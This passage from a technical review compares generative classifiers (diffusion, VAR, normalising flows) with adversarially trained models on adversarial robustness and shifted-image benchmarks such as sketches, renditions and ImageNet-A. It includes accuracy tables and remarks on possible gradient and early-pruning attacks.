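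The main results don't include any crafted perturbations, so the classifier's adversarial robustness is unknown. An attack would have to deal with the quantiser, which gives no useful gradient because a feature's nearest codebook entry either stays the same or jumps to another. BPDA should handle this well.

The attacker could also target the shortcut that makes the classifier fast. The classifier first scores all classes using only the six coarsest scales of tokens, keeps the best ten, scores those in full, and applies the noise samples to the best three. If a perturbation pushes the true class out of the top ten, the later, more careful stages never score it. Diffusion classifiers that eliminate classes early have the same weakness. One version scores every class with 25 noise samples and uses 250 only for the top five.

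### Shortcuts and unfamiliar images

Generative classifiers have a better record under distribution shift, where no attacker chooses the changes. Besides their result on Waterbirds, Li and colleagues found that diffusion classifiers for images and autoregressive ones for text improved more with scale on shifted data than discriminative models did. The generative classifiers didn't need to know in advance which cues were misleading. But a classifier can do well on shifted data and badly under attack, as the plain diffusion classifier's fall from 94% to 36% shows.

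Not all generative classifiers resist shifted data either. The VAR study compared several kinds on ImageNet-100 and on three collections of unusual images: sketches, artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify.

| Classifier | ImageNet-100 | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 44.0% | 2.0% |
| ViT-B/16, a discriminative transformer | 94.2% | 52.0% | 52.5% | 21.7% |
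| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 53.7% | 38.3% | 16.2% |
| VAR classifier | 89.3% | 34.0% | 33.1% | 10.0% |
| Normalising flow | 51.1% | 14.6% | 13.2% | 3.2% |

The VAR classifier uses 89 times less computation than the diffusion classifier and is almost as accurate on ordinary photographs, but it is far less accurate on sketches. It beats ResNet-50 only on ImageNet-A, where the photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, so that comparison favours almost any other model. The flow's results look too low, because Mackowiak and colleagues reported 67.3% for a flow trained with the same weighting on all 1,000 classes, which should be harder.

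Yi-Chung Chen and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier's strength on sketches probably comes from training to remove noise rather than from modelling the data itself. The same may be true of its robustness to attacks, since the network retrained with a classification loss lost all its robustness. Training on noisy images alone doesn't seem to be enough. Huang and colleagues used features from a diffusion model to guide adversarial training and got 64.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.4% without a guide. When the features came from a similar network trained to classify noisy images, accuracy was only 62.6%.

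### Adversarially trained classifiers today

RDC's lead over adversarial training has shrunk since 2023. Huang and colleagues' best model keeps 72.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 70.9% for the strongest model in the RDC paper. The table compares RDC's figures with recent ones for adversarially trained models, all under L∞ limits on the perturbations.

| Data and limit | Classifier | Clean | Robust |
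|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RDC (512 images) | 89.9% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RDC (128 images) | 80.5% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 76.3% | 56.4% |

RDC's 75.7% comes from only 512 images, which gives it a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so its lead on CIFAR-10 could be chance. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is larger, but the margin of error there is also larger, at almost 9 points. The figures for adversarially trained models are also more trustworthy than RDC's. AutoAttack works well on ordinary networks with no randomness or search, and researchers have used it to test adversarially trained models for years, whereas against RDC it depended on approximate gradients.

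On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a stronger adversarially trained model, a large transformer with 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy. It also measures how much such training lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, its best unprotected model reaches 99.4%, while the robust models it covers under the L∞ limit range from 82% to 94%. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a very large adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10.

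Diffusion models also contribute to these results by producing training images. Huang and colleagues' model, which scored 72.0%, was trained on 50 million synthetic images from a diffusion model. In one set of comparisons without their feature guide, a network trained only on real images scored 55.3%, and one of similar size trained with 20 million synthetic images scored 67.3%. Such a classifier labels an image in a single pass through one network, so the diffusion model adds no computation at test time and gives the attacker no sampling or optimisation stage to exploit.
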